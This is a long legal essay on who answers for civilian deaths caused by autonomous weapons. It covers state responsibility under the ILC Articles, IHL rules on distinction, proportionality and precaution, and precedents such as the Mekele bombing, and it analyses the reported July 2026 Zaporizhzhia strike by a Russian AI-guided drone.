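# Who answers for harms caused by autonomous weapons: state responsibility, command responsibility, combatant immunity and strict liability

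## Autonomous weapons and the ways the law assigns responsibility

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by a human operator. People still decide to build it, to load it with descriptions of targets and to launch it at a certain place and time, but nobody approves the particular attack. When such a weapon kills people whom the law protects, the law of state responsibility, the criminal law of war crimes and the law of civil damages all bear on who must answer for the deaths. The judges and treaty drafters who developed these bodies of law mostly had in mind weapons whose targets a person had chosen.

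### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above closely follows the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the negotiating draft of a UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems. (The group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.) Under the draft, a weapon can still count as autonomous if a human operator sets the target parameters beforehand. A drone instructed to look for fuel tanks at one address is therefore autonomous if it finds and attacks a tank by itself. The definition also does not mention artificial intelligence (AI), so a weapon that recognises its targets by simple hand-written rules could meet it.

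A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its pilot watches through a camera, picks the target and steers by radio or fibre-optic cable. The boundary has become harder to see, because many piloted drones now carry software for what soldiers call the "last mile". Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, explains that a human pilot selects the target on these models and the software only completes the approach. Other drones fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so a person chose the point of impact there too. Armies have an obvious reason to adopt autonomous drones, which need no pilot, because pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine.

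Software that only recommends targets is different because a person approves or rejects each recommendation. Amnesty International and Access Now, in a statement that appears in Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, also object to this software, arguing that its speed and scale leave too little room for the law of war. Their objection has merit, since someone who approves a strike after a few seconds may add very little judgement to it. But the approval still matters for assigning responsibility, because investigators can trace a specific decision to a specific person and time.

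### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict whatever technology is used. The three IHL rules that matter most here appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine.

*Distinction* requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A civilian object, such as a petrol station, becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. The rule also forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and the use of weapons that cannot be directed at one.

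*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. An attacker may not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker expected, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach, and an attack expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if it harms few civilians.

Those who plan or decide upon an attack have a duty to take *precautions in attack*. They must do everything feasible to verify targets and to avoid or minimise civilian harm, including by their choice of weapon and by calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. After launch, they cannot control a drone that has no radio link, so they have to take every precaution beforehand or build it into the machine.

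Machines can decide faster than people, which makes it harder to say which precautions are feasible. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap*, an article on software that recommends strikes, argues that lawyers have always measured feasibility against human decision time and that the concept now needs revision. That conclusion seems hasty, because the duty to take feasible precautions also covers the choice of weapon, and a commander who picks a weapon that nobody can stop makes that choice at human speed. Kramer reports that some experts think the law should eventually require AI in weapons, because a drone that can observe its target before striking is safer than an artillery shell that cannot. On their view, autonomy could count as a precaution if it worked well enough.

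A breach of these rules does not require a guilty mind. Volodymyr Hryshko, a lawyer interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Repeated Russian missile-targeting failures may themselves violate the laws of war*, says that repeatedly failing to take feasible precautions may be a violation whether or not anyone meant to harm civilians. A war crime does require intent, knowledge or recklessness, depending on the crime, so an attack can be unlawful without anyone having committed a crime.

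### A state, a defendant or a debtor

Three sorts of legal case can follow an unlawful killing in war, and they differ in nearly everything that matters to a victim.

| | Responsibility of a state | Criminal guilt of a person | Civil liability for damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Usually another state | A national or international prosecutor | The victim or the family, usually in a national court |
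| Against whom | The state whose forces used the weapon | A soldier, commander or other individual | A state, a company or sometimes an individual |
| What the case turns on | Conduct of the state that breaches one of its obligations | A crime, including its mental element | Harm, its cause and usually negligence |
| Usual standard of proof | No single fixed standard; the International Court of Justice demands fully conclusive evidence for the gravest charges | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not, in common-law countries |
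| Result | A duty to stop and to make reparation | Punishment, usually prison | Money |

A judgment against a state does not send anyone to prison. Cases against states also proceed independently of prosecutions of soldiers, so a soldier's conviction does not settle what the state owes. Strict liability, or liability for harm without proof of intent or negligence, applies mainly in civil cases.

Ukraine already brings criminal cases over attacks with piloted drones. In June 2026, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026), Ukrainian prosecutors named ten servicemen of Russia's 404th Motor Rifle Regiment over drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region and served notices of suspicion on them in absentia. The International Criminal Court also has jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory, though it has little prospect of getting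 a defendant into court. Arrest is a problem for every war crime in this conflict, but autonomy makes a difference to proof. According to T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack*, an analysis of piloted drones from a Ukrainian initiative that documents war crimes, footage of a drone pursuing one individual helps to establish what the operator knew and which target he chose. A recording from an autonomous drone would show what the software did, so prosecutors would have to establish the operator's knowledge from other evidence, such as orders, test reports or the way someone configured the weapon.

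Even when humans choose the targets, that kind of proof is hard to get. According to Euromaidan Press, the Ukrainian group Truth Hounds investigated four Russian missile strikes and found a war crime in only one, the June 2023 strike on a pizzeria in Kramatorsk that killed 13 people. It left the other three unresolved.

### Four kinds of wrongful killing

Whether any of these cases can succeed depends a good deal on how the killing happened. Suppose an army has a drone that recognises fuel tanks, and the drone kills civilians.

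Deliberate misuse is the simplest version. Someone sends the drone to a place where only civilians will be, wanting it to kill them or knowing that it will. The weapon is then an instrument like a rifle, and its autonomy changes little about who is responsible.

A person uses a drone recklessly when they are aware of a substantial risk that it will hit civilians and launch it anyway. For example, a commander might launch a drone after reading trial results that showed its software mistakes water tanks on apartment roofs for fuel tanks.

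In careless use, the commander was unaware of the risk, but a reasonable officer in his position would have discovered it. For example, he may never have opened the trial results, or his staff may have loaded terrain images taken before the apartment block in the flight path was built.

The last case is an unforeseeable error. The army tested the drone properly and used it within its limits, but it failed in a way no test would have predicted. Calling this killing wrongful means that the victims were not lawful targets and that their deaths were not the expected side effect of a lawful attack. Nobody necessarily broke a rule, since those who planned the attack may have taken every feasible precaution.

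The line between recklessness and carelessness is hard to draw for weapons that rely on machine learning, in which a system derives its own rules from large amounts of data. Everyone who uses such a system knows in general that it can behave unpredictably. If that were enough for recklessness, nearly every launch would be reckless, but if the user had to know of the specific failure, hardly any would be. Much of the legal argument about autonomous weapons concerns where between these points a court would draw the line.

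### Where the idea of an accountability gap came from

An accountability gap exists when a weapon causes a serious wrongful harm and no person or body has to answer for it under existing law. The idea began in philosophical work on machines in general. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the ordinary view that the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does because they control it. Matthias argued that this view fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Their makers and operators cannot fully predict what the machines will do, even in principle, so it would be unjust to blame them for it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

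Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and considered who could be blamed. He argued that the programmers may have warned that the system could attack the wrong targets, and that an autonomous system makes choices they did not dictate. The commanding officer gave an order but did not determine how the aircraft carried it out. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

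Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic turned the philosophical point into a legal one in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They examined the criminal and civil liability of operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers, found serious obstacles in each case, and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Matthias and Sparrow wrote about the blame a person deserves, but the law often holds people and states liable for harms they neither intended nor controlled. This is one reason lawyers still dispute whether the gap is real.

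The idea is now part of the discussion of actual weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?*, an analysis of drone swarms in Ukraine, mainly argues that where anyone can later locate responsibility depends on the rule by which a swarm combines its members' readings into one action, which engineers and commanders settle long before the flight. Ачкасова (2026), in *Роботи-вбивці літатимуть у небі* ("Killer robots will fly in the sky"), reports that Ukrainian manufacturers consider the risks of mass use too high for now, and that one of them asked who bears responsibility if a child dies. In the GGE on LAWS's draft, states agreed provisionally that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". That rules out the machine, one of Sparrow's candidates, but leaves open which of the human candidates is responsible.

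### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, reported that by that evening the State Emergency Service had counted two dead, an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man, and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. A third victim died later. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a student whose age it gives as 19, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The strike was treated as one of many until 24 August, when Kramer reported in the *New York Times* that no human pilot had guided the drone.

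According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, operators programmed the drone to fly to one particular petrol station. Terrain images in its memory let it stay on course by following visual landmarks. Close to the station, the software was to pick the exact point of attack by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, according to the same article, and detonated near people sheltering below.

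So the three people died because the drone hit a wall on its way to a target, not because the software mistook them for one. People had chosen the general type of target, and the software had chosen the particular one. If the station was an ordinary civilian one, the decision to attack it was unlawful before the drone took off. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, and also at military recruitment centres. They do not know why Russia picked these targets for its tests. If attacking the station did serve the Russian war aim of cutting military fuel supplies, the questions would be whether the attack was proportionate and whether Russia took adequate precautions, above all in sending an experimental drone past an apartment building.

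Ukrainian drone experts, military commanders and a forensic team established these facts from wreckage. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), they first noted that the drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have steered them. The one that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Without radio, the drones probably could not pool their readings as a swarm would, so each seems to have made its decisions independently. Inside, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could therefore view the terrain images and read code that showed which types of object the drone had been trained to attack.

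Sources outside Ukraine support some of this account. *New York Times* reporters saw the debris of two other drones and photographed the modules in them, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins. The company does not sell the product in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. The reading of the code and the reported absence of radio signals come from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, and Meduza points out that the wreck of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. The combination of a minicomputer and missing antennas makes the case strong. A minicomputer alone would prove little, because drones with last-mile software need one too. That the drone was targeting propane tanks is still an inference from its training, since it crashed before it reached any.

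This may not have been the first killing by an autonomous weapon in the war. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, made the narrower claim to Kramer that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine told reporters that Russia had been testing these drones over the city since May.

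Gizmodo reported in August that Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident, and Russia does not appear to have responded since. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the drone was built to do but hardly anything about what its operators had learned from two months of test flights. Whether the launch was reckless or careless depends on what the operators knew.

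## When a state is responsible for what its weapon does

To convict the people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone, a prosecutor would have to prove what they knew or intended. Ukraine could establish Russia's responsibility without naming any of them. It would have to show that the launch counts in law as an act of Russia and that it broke a rule binding on Russia.

Both requirements come from Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers usually call the ILC Articles. The commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its articles apply to any international obligation, whether it concerns fishing rights or the conduct of war. Lawyers call the first requirement attribution and the second breach.

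The ILC Articles are not a treaty, but international courts cite them often and treat most of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the latest debate in the General Assembly's legal committee, states again failed to agree in November 2025 on whether to turn the articles into a treaty, and will return to the question in 2028. Some delegations feared that negotiations would reopen points already settled.

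### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Article 4 covers the organs of a state, meaning every person or body with that status under its national law. Soldiers, the officials who buy weapons and the engineers in a defence ministry are all organs. Under Article 7, the state answers for their conduct even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. For example, a drone operator who ignores an order to keep the drone away from apartment blocks still acts for his state.

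People and companies outside the government can also act for a state. Article 5 covers those whom the law of the state empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm with a statutory power to detain prisoners. Article 8 covers people with no official status if they carry out the conduct in question on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

A broader rule applies to armed forces. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", with no requirement that they act in an official capacity. Read literally, that includes a soldier who robs a house while on leave. Article 55 of the ILC Articles gives precedence to special rules of this kind, though some lawyers doubt that the drafters of Article 91 meant to go so far. The difference should seldom matter for drones,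 because a soldier who launches his unit's drone out of a private grudge is using means that his position gives him. In 1929 a French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible for officers who had shot a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, after failing to extort money from him, partly because they had used such means.

### Whether a rule written for persons covers a machine

Because an autonomous weapon is neither a person nor a member of the armed forces, some writers conclude that its actions may not be attributable to anyone. Gerald Mako argues in *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that when such systems act unpredictably and without specific human direction, their actions are difficult to attribute to a state under the ILC Articles.

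This argument seems wrong about where the state's act lies. Mako counts mines among the oldest autonomous weapons. A mine goes off with no operator present, and the person who laid it does not know who will set it off. Yet lawyers ask who laid the mine, where and why, not whether it was an organ of the state. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal that the two states created after their war of 1998 to 2000, took this approach to landmines in April 2004. It could hold Eritrea liable only if it found that Eritrean forces had used mines to target civilians or had used them indiscriminately. The evidence mostly placed the mines around Eritrean trenches, where they were lawful in principle, so the claim failed.

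Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, applies the same reasoning to weapons that rely on AI. IHL imposes its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack. A commander who sends out a weapon without being able to foresee that it will engage only lawful targets has already breached those duties. Because the commander is an organ of the state, the state is responsible, and nobody needs to attribute anything to the machine. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, likewise concludes that a state remains responsible for its military's acts even if machines carried them out.

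Pacholska finds this result unfair when a weapon has passed its legal review and a commander uses it in conditions just like those of the tests, but it attacks civilians anyway. If the state's responsibility depends on wrongful conduct by the commander, she argues, the commander would have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges. She therefore suggests that states could treat certain future weapons as their "agents". The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, used that word in 1949 for any person through whom the United Nations acts, and Pacholska sees nothing in the definition that would exclude an object. She presents the proposal as a change to the law, and it covers only machines that can change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework, none of which existed when she wrote.

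The change may not be necessary, because a tribunal can find a state responsible without anyone charging an individual. The change would also settle only attribution, so the victims' state would still have to prove a breach. That would be harder if the law treated a machine without beliefs as the attacker, because some IHL rules may depend on what the attacker believed.

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) note in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that so many people develop, buy and use these weapons that it may be hard to establish when and where someone committed a breach. This is a serious obstacle in a criminal trial, where each defendant answers for his own conduct, but less so in a claim against a state, because a procurement officer who ignored test results and a crew that loaded the wrong images would both be organs of the same state.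 The claimant would still have to prove that at least one of them did something wrong.

### Contractors, hijackers and suppliers

Suppose an army hires a company to fly its autonomous drones. If national law makes the company's crews part of the armed forces, Article 4 and Article 91 apply to them as to any soldier. If the law merely delegates a governmental task to the company, Article 5 applies. Otherwise the claimant has to rely on Article 8. A contract that orders a particular strike is an instruction, so the strike is an act of the state. If the contract did not order the attack, the case is harder, because the claimant has to prove that the state directed or controlled it.

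International courts disagree about how much control a state must have over an armed group to be responsible for the group's conduct. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ considered American support for the contras, a rebel group. According to the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, which reproduces the commission's commentary on Article 8, the court held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' conduct in general, because dependence and support were not enough. The state had to have effective control over the operation in which the violations took place. In *Tadić* (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only overall control of an organised armed group, meaning a role in organising, coordinating or planning its military actions.

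Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, prefers the *Tadić* test of overall control for attacks that involve AI, arguing that opaque algorithms and weakening human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a violation. But opaque software mainly makes it hard to tell why a weapon chose its target. The usual evidence that a ministry gave a company a target list (contracts, payments, messages, witnesses) is no harder to find than before. Human control over a weapon is also different from effective control over an operation. A company may be unable to recall a drone after launch while the state that hired it still decides where and when every drone flies. In any case, the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of attribution in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, so a state that sues there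 has to meet the stricter test of effective control.

A claimant does not always have to identify who fired the weapon. In 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, in territory that separatists held. Musmeci's *The “MH17” judgment and its legal implications* uses the Dutch judgment of November 2022 against three men as a starting point to examine whether Russia had overall control over the separatists. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing without deciding whether separatists or Russian soldiers had launched the missile, because Russia was responsible for the actions of both. An investigator who has drone wreckage but no launch site can make the same argument if every plausible crew was acting for the same state.

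If hackers take over an army's drone and send it into a market, the attack is not an act of the army's state, because the hackers are working against it. It is an act of another state if the hackers are that state's organs or act on its instructions. The army's state may still be responsible for its own omissions, which Article 2 also covers. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ found Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors whose ships struck mines in Albanian waters. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but held that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. A state that learns of a hijacking and warns nobody would be in a similar position. A state might also breach its duty to take precautions if it fielded a weapon it knew was easy to hijack. A drone without a radio link is hard to take over in flight, so tampering is more likely before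 launch, when someone loads its software or target images.

Under Article 16, a state that supplies the weapon is responsible if it aids another state in a wrongful act, knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and would itself act wrongfully by doing the same thing. Zigane adds, citing the International Law Commission's commentary, that the supplier must give the aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act, and that the aid must actually do so.

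The knowledge requirement protects most suppliers of autonomous weapons at first. A state that sells a drone with an undiscovered defect does not know that the buyer will use it unlawfully. That changes if the state keeps delivering drones, software or spare parts after credible reports that the buyer is using them to attack homes. Zigane argues that American aid to Israel meets the conditions because UN reports have documented violations involving AI and the aid serves a policy of supporting Israeli operations. The argument about knowledge is stronger than the one about purpose. A state can support a war without meaning to support the unlawful attacks in it, so a court would want evidence connecting the aid to those attacks.

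Article 16 applies only to aid between states. When a state arms a rebel group, the claimant has to rely on Article 8 or on the supplier's own obligations, above all the duty in the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for IHL. Private sales have an even weaker link to the state. Nvidia's sales of minicomputers through ordinary commercial channels are not acts of the United States, so a claim against Washington over the module in the Zaporizhzhia drone would fail for lack of attribution. But if a government's own technicians updated the target library of a foreign army's drones during a war, that government would be doing more than supplying weapons and might be directly responsible for what its technicians did.

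### Breach without a general requirement of fault

Attribution therefore seldom fails when a regular army launches the weapon. Breach is harder to establish. The International Law Commission decided against a general rule that a state must be at fault. In its commentary on Article 2, the commission explained that intention matters only if the obligation in question includes a mental element, so whether a state must be at fault depends on the particular rule of IHL.

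In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission of inquiry found the firing unjustifiable, and Russia paid compensation. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) notes that the commission found this despite the absence of military negligence by the Russian commander, and concludes that it applied a principle of absolute liability, under which a mistake is no excuse. But Britain was not a party to that war and its fishermen were entitled not to be attacked at all, so the incident offers little guidance on killings between two states at war, where some civilian deaths are lawful.

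### Whether an honest mistake breaches distinction

Pacholska imagines a military base that relies on an automated defence system to watch its perimeter. Fighters attack a nearby village, and the villagers flee towards the base after dark, carrying machetes to protect themselves. The system identifies them as a possible threat. The commander orders lights and audio warnings, but the villagers ignore them. The commander then asks human sentries for confirmation, and they wrongly report hostile intent. The commander authorises the system to fire.

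Those who read the rule of distinction as purely objective consider it broken here, because the villagers were civilians and the fire was aimed at them. They point out that Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be made "wilfully" to count as a grave breach, which is a crime, but does not use that word in the basic rules in Articles 48, 51 and 52. They infer that the drafters did not intend the basic rules to require a mental element.

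Pacholska disagrees and finds it defensible to say that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach distinction, because directing an attack at something requires some idea of what it is. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have interpreted the rule as requiring intent. In a 2005 award on other fronts of the war, the Claims Commission found that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but saw no proof of deliberate or otherwise unlawful attacks. In a 2017 case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, an English court stated that the principle prohibits *intentional* attacks on civilians. Pacholska also relies on the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg, under which judges assess a commander's decision on the information he had at the time.

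Pacholska rejects one common argument for her own conclusion. States often pay the families of people killed by mistake while denying any legal duty to do so, and some scholars infer that such mistakes are lawful. She replies that states pay in the same way for obvious violations, so the form of payment does not show whether a killing was lawful.

The judicial support she cites is thin. The 2005 award concerned shelling in a combat zone, and the commission mentioned indiscriminate attacks as an alternative to deliberate ones, so it did not treat intent as essential to every violation. The English judges were not considering a mistaken attack. By contrast, Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing* (2020) concludes that Iran probably violated IHL when it shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 that January, even if its forces fired by mistake. The European Court of Human Rights found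 that whoever shot down Flight 17 most likely believed it to be a military aircraft, but still found that Russia had breached the rules of distinction and precaution. The crew had done nothing to verify the target, however, so the court did not have to decide whether a mistake made despite careful checks would also be a breach.

After the downing of Flight 752, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic wrote a series of essays on mistakes of fact that considered each body of law separately. The law of state responsibility has no general defence of mistake, so a mistake may be treated differently under the rules on self-defence than under IHL or human rights law. Regojo Montero (2022), in *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft*, also describes the treatment of such mistakes across four fields of international law as fragmented. Considering each body of law separately explains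 how Dogger Bank and Pacholska's conclusion can both be right. It does not settle what "directed" means in the IHL rule, which no court has squarely decided.

Pacholska has the stronger argument about the word, but the disagreement matters only when an army took every feasible precaution and still aimed at civilians by mistake. A mistake is reasonable only if the attacker did everything feasible to avoid it. An attacker who did less has breached the duty to take precautions, whatever one's view of distinction.

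Pacholska argues that this remaining gap belongs to IHL and has nothing to do with AI, since it makes no legal difference whether the false information came from software or from sentries. The rule does treat the two alike, but autonomy could make the gap much larger in practice. A sentry who makes a mistake can explain afterwards what he saw. If software makes mistakes that nobody can explain or predict, armies will be able to describe more of their mistakes as reasonable. The size of the gap would then depend largely on how strictly tribunals interpret the duty of precaution.

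### Precautions and the bombing of Mekele

Armies use the word "mistake" for very different failures. *Mistakes in War* (Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, 2024) describes two American examples. After the 2015 air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, the United States disciplined sixteen service members but called the strike a "tragic accident" and said it was not a war crime. The Pentagon called a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, a "tragic mistake". State responsibility depends on whether the attackers did what Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires, and calling a strike an accident or a mistake does not settle that.

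Article 57 requires precautions in attack. If nobody can recall a drone after launch, the main evidence in any later case will be the choice of weapon, the test data and the planned route.

The Claims Commission applied Article 57 to a state that pleaded accident. On 5 June 1998 Eritrea sent four aircraft, one after another, to attack the airport at Mekele in northern Ethiopia. The first carried no bombs and strafed the airport. The second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. At about five in the afternoon the third dropped its cluster bombs on the Ayder School and the houses around it, about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia said the bombing of that area killed 53 civilians in all, including 12 schoolchildren, and wounded 185.

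Ethiopia claimed that the fourth aircraft had bombed the same neighbourhood an hour later, and that two such errors in a row were too unlikely to be accidental. Eritrea admitted one strike and called it an accident in the course of a lawful operation. The commission found, from witnesses, video, hospital records and a contemporary press report, that the fourth aircraft had hit the same neighbourhood, but it did not believe that Eritrea had bombed it deliberately. Eritrea had every reason to use its few aircraft against the Ethiopian air force, and none to start a contest in bombing civilians with an enemy stronger in the air.

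The cause of the error remained unknown. The aircraft had computerised aiming systems, and the commission thought it possible that in the confusion of the day someone had loaded both computers with the same inaccurate data. The third pilot might also have released the bombs too early, and the fourth might have aimed at the smoke. The commission accepted the airport as a target and the choice of weapons. It also accepted the use of inexperienced pilots and ground crew, since Eritrea had very few others and the law does not require precautions that are practically impossible.

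The commission still found that Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions. Two of the three bomb runs had come nowhere near their targets, which in the commission's view showed "a lack of essential care". Afterwards the deputy commander of the air force questioned only the third pilot, nobody inspected the aircraft or their computers, and the commission saw no evidence of changes in training. Eritrea also refused to identify the pilots. Because Eritrea held all the critical information, the commission drew adverse inferences from its absence, which the ICJ had said in *Corfu Channel* a court may do. It held Eritrea liable for the deaths, injuries and damage that the two aircraft caused.

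This ruling is probably the most useful precedent for autonomous weapons. The tribunal did not determine why the bombs fell where they did, and it treated the possibility of bad data in a computer as part of Eritrea's conduct of the attack. A state suing over a drone would not necessarily have to explain the drone's software. It could rely on the rate of failure, what the attacking army did after the first failures, and that army's refusal to disclose its records. Bo and colleagues observe that digital logs could make such weapons easier to investigate than older ones, and a state that withheld its logs would invite the same inference.

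The ruling has limits as a guide. The commission required clear and convincing evidence, and two failures out of three were striking, while one in a hundred would not have been. Eritrea had also agreed to appear. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*, the tribunal ruled on liability first and damages later, and delivered final awards in August 2009, eleven years after the bombing.

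### Weapon reviews

Long before any attack, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military objective when they use it as intended. If they can, the reviewers may still set conditions, such as a ban on use in cities.

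Autonomy makes this review harder and more important. For an artillery shell, reviewers can rely on measurements of how far shots scatter. For a drone that recognises objects, they need to know how often it errs in the weather, light and surroundings where the army will use it. They also have to repeat part of the review when engineers retrain the software, because the retrained drone may behave like a new weapon. Kuwali suggests that a state's liability may depend in practice on whether it lawfully reviewed the weapon and whether the weapon operated under human supervision and within predictable limits.

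Article 36, however, is a weak basis for a claim. States do not have to publish their reviews, and few are known to conduct them systematically. The article requires a state to make a determination, so a state that reviewed a weapon in good faith but reached the wrong answer can argue that it complied. Pacholska accepts only that an overlooked design failure could make a state responsible under certain conditions. Many weapons that are lawful on an open battlefield but dangerous in a town would also pass review.

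If a state has not reviewed a weapon and has no test results, it cannot easily persuade a tribunal that its army reasonably trusted the weapon, that the army took all feasible precautions in choosing it, or that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

### Malfunctions and force majeure

Suppose a drone's engine fails and the drone falls on a house. Nobody directed an attack at the house, so the army did not breach the rule of distinction, and lawyers have traditionally held that harm from a technical fault does not violate IHL. If the army maintained the drone properly and planned the route carefully, it did not breach its duty to take precautions either.

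A recognition error does not necessarily belong in the same category. Pacholska warns, with good reason, that treating every failure of military AI as a technical error would be troublesome as policy. If tests show that a drone takes one water tank in fifty for a fuel tank, a drone that attacks a water tank has performed as the tests predicted. The engineers might call it an error, but a commander who launched fifty drones should have expected about one such mistake, and had to take that into account in deciding whether, where and how to use them.

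A state whose weapon breaks a rule may plead force majeure under Article 23 of the ILC Articles. It must show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to perform the obligation. The plea is not available if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or with other factors, or if the state assumed the risk. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually class a simple mechanical malfunction, unlike a design failure, as force majeure.

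A state cannot plead force majeure if it assumed the risk of the event. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the state must have accepted that risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Launching a weapon that nobody can fully predict hardly meets that test, but the plea usually fails for other reasons. An event is not unforeseen if the army knew in general that its software misidentifies objects, even if nobody could say when the next error would come. Compliance was also possible, since the army could have kept the drone on the ground, sent it by another route or used a different weapon. Force majeure is more plausible for something like a lightning strike that damages a well-tested drone in flight.

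Two further provisions limit the defence. Under Article 26, it cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that no state may depart from it. The International Law Commission has since included the basic rules of IHL among its examples of such norms. Under Article 27, a state may still owe compensation for material loss even if the defence succeeds.

Some killings are therefore not the responsibility of any state. An army broke no rule if it reviewed its weapon properly, took every feasible precaution and suffered a failure that no test would have revealed. The commission's articles deal only with wrongful acts. According to its commentary, a duty to pay for harm from lawful conduct would have to come from a separate rule. IHL has no such rule for civilians who die in lawful attacks.

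### The Zaporizhzhia strike under both steps

Attribution should be the easy part of a claim over the deaths of 6 July. The drone was a Molniya, a Russian model, and Meduza reports that such drones reached the city in large, successive waves, as they would in an army's attack. Ukraine would have to prove that Russian forces launched the drone, but not which unit did. Nor would it have to prove that the drone was autonomous, because an attack by a Russian pilot would also be Russia's act. If the launch crew worked for a manufacturer testing its product, Ukraine would have to rely on Article 5 or Article 8. But a company could hardly fly attack drones into a defended city, among waves of others, unless the army had told it to.

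The strongest argument for a breach concerns the choice of target. If the petrol station served ordinary motorists, the breach was complete at launch, even though the drone never arrived. Neither side of the debate about honest mistakes would excuse it, because the planners knew they were targeting a petrol station and could only have been mistaken about its military use.

Russia could reply that the station supplied Ukrainian forces. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* examines when oil infrastructure becomes a military objective, a question on which the United States takes a wider view than most states. It also cautions that outsiders seldom have all the attacker's information, and Russia may have had intelligence about military vehicles at the station. But the debate mainly concerns refineries, depots and other large installations.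 To justify an attack on one city petrol station, Russia would need evidence about that station.

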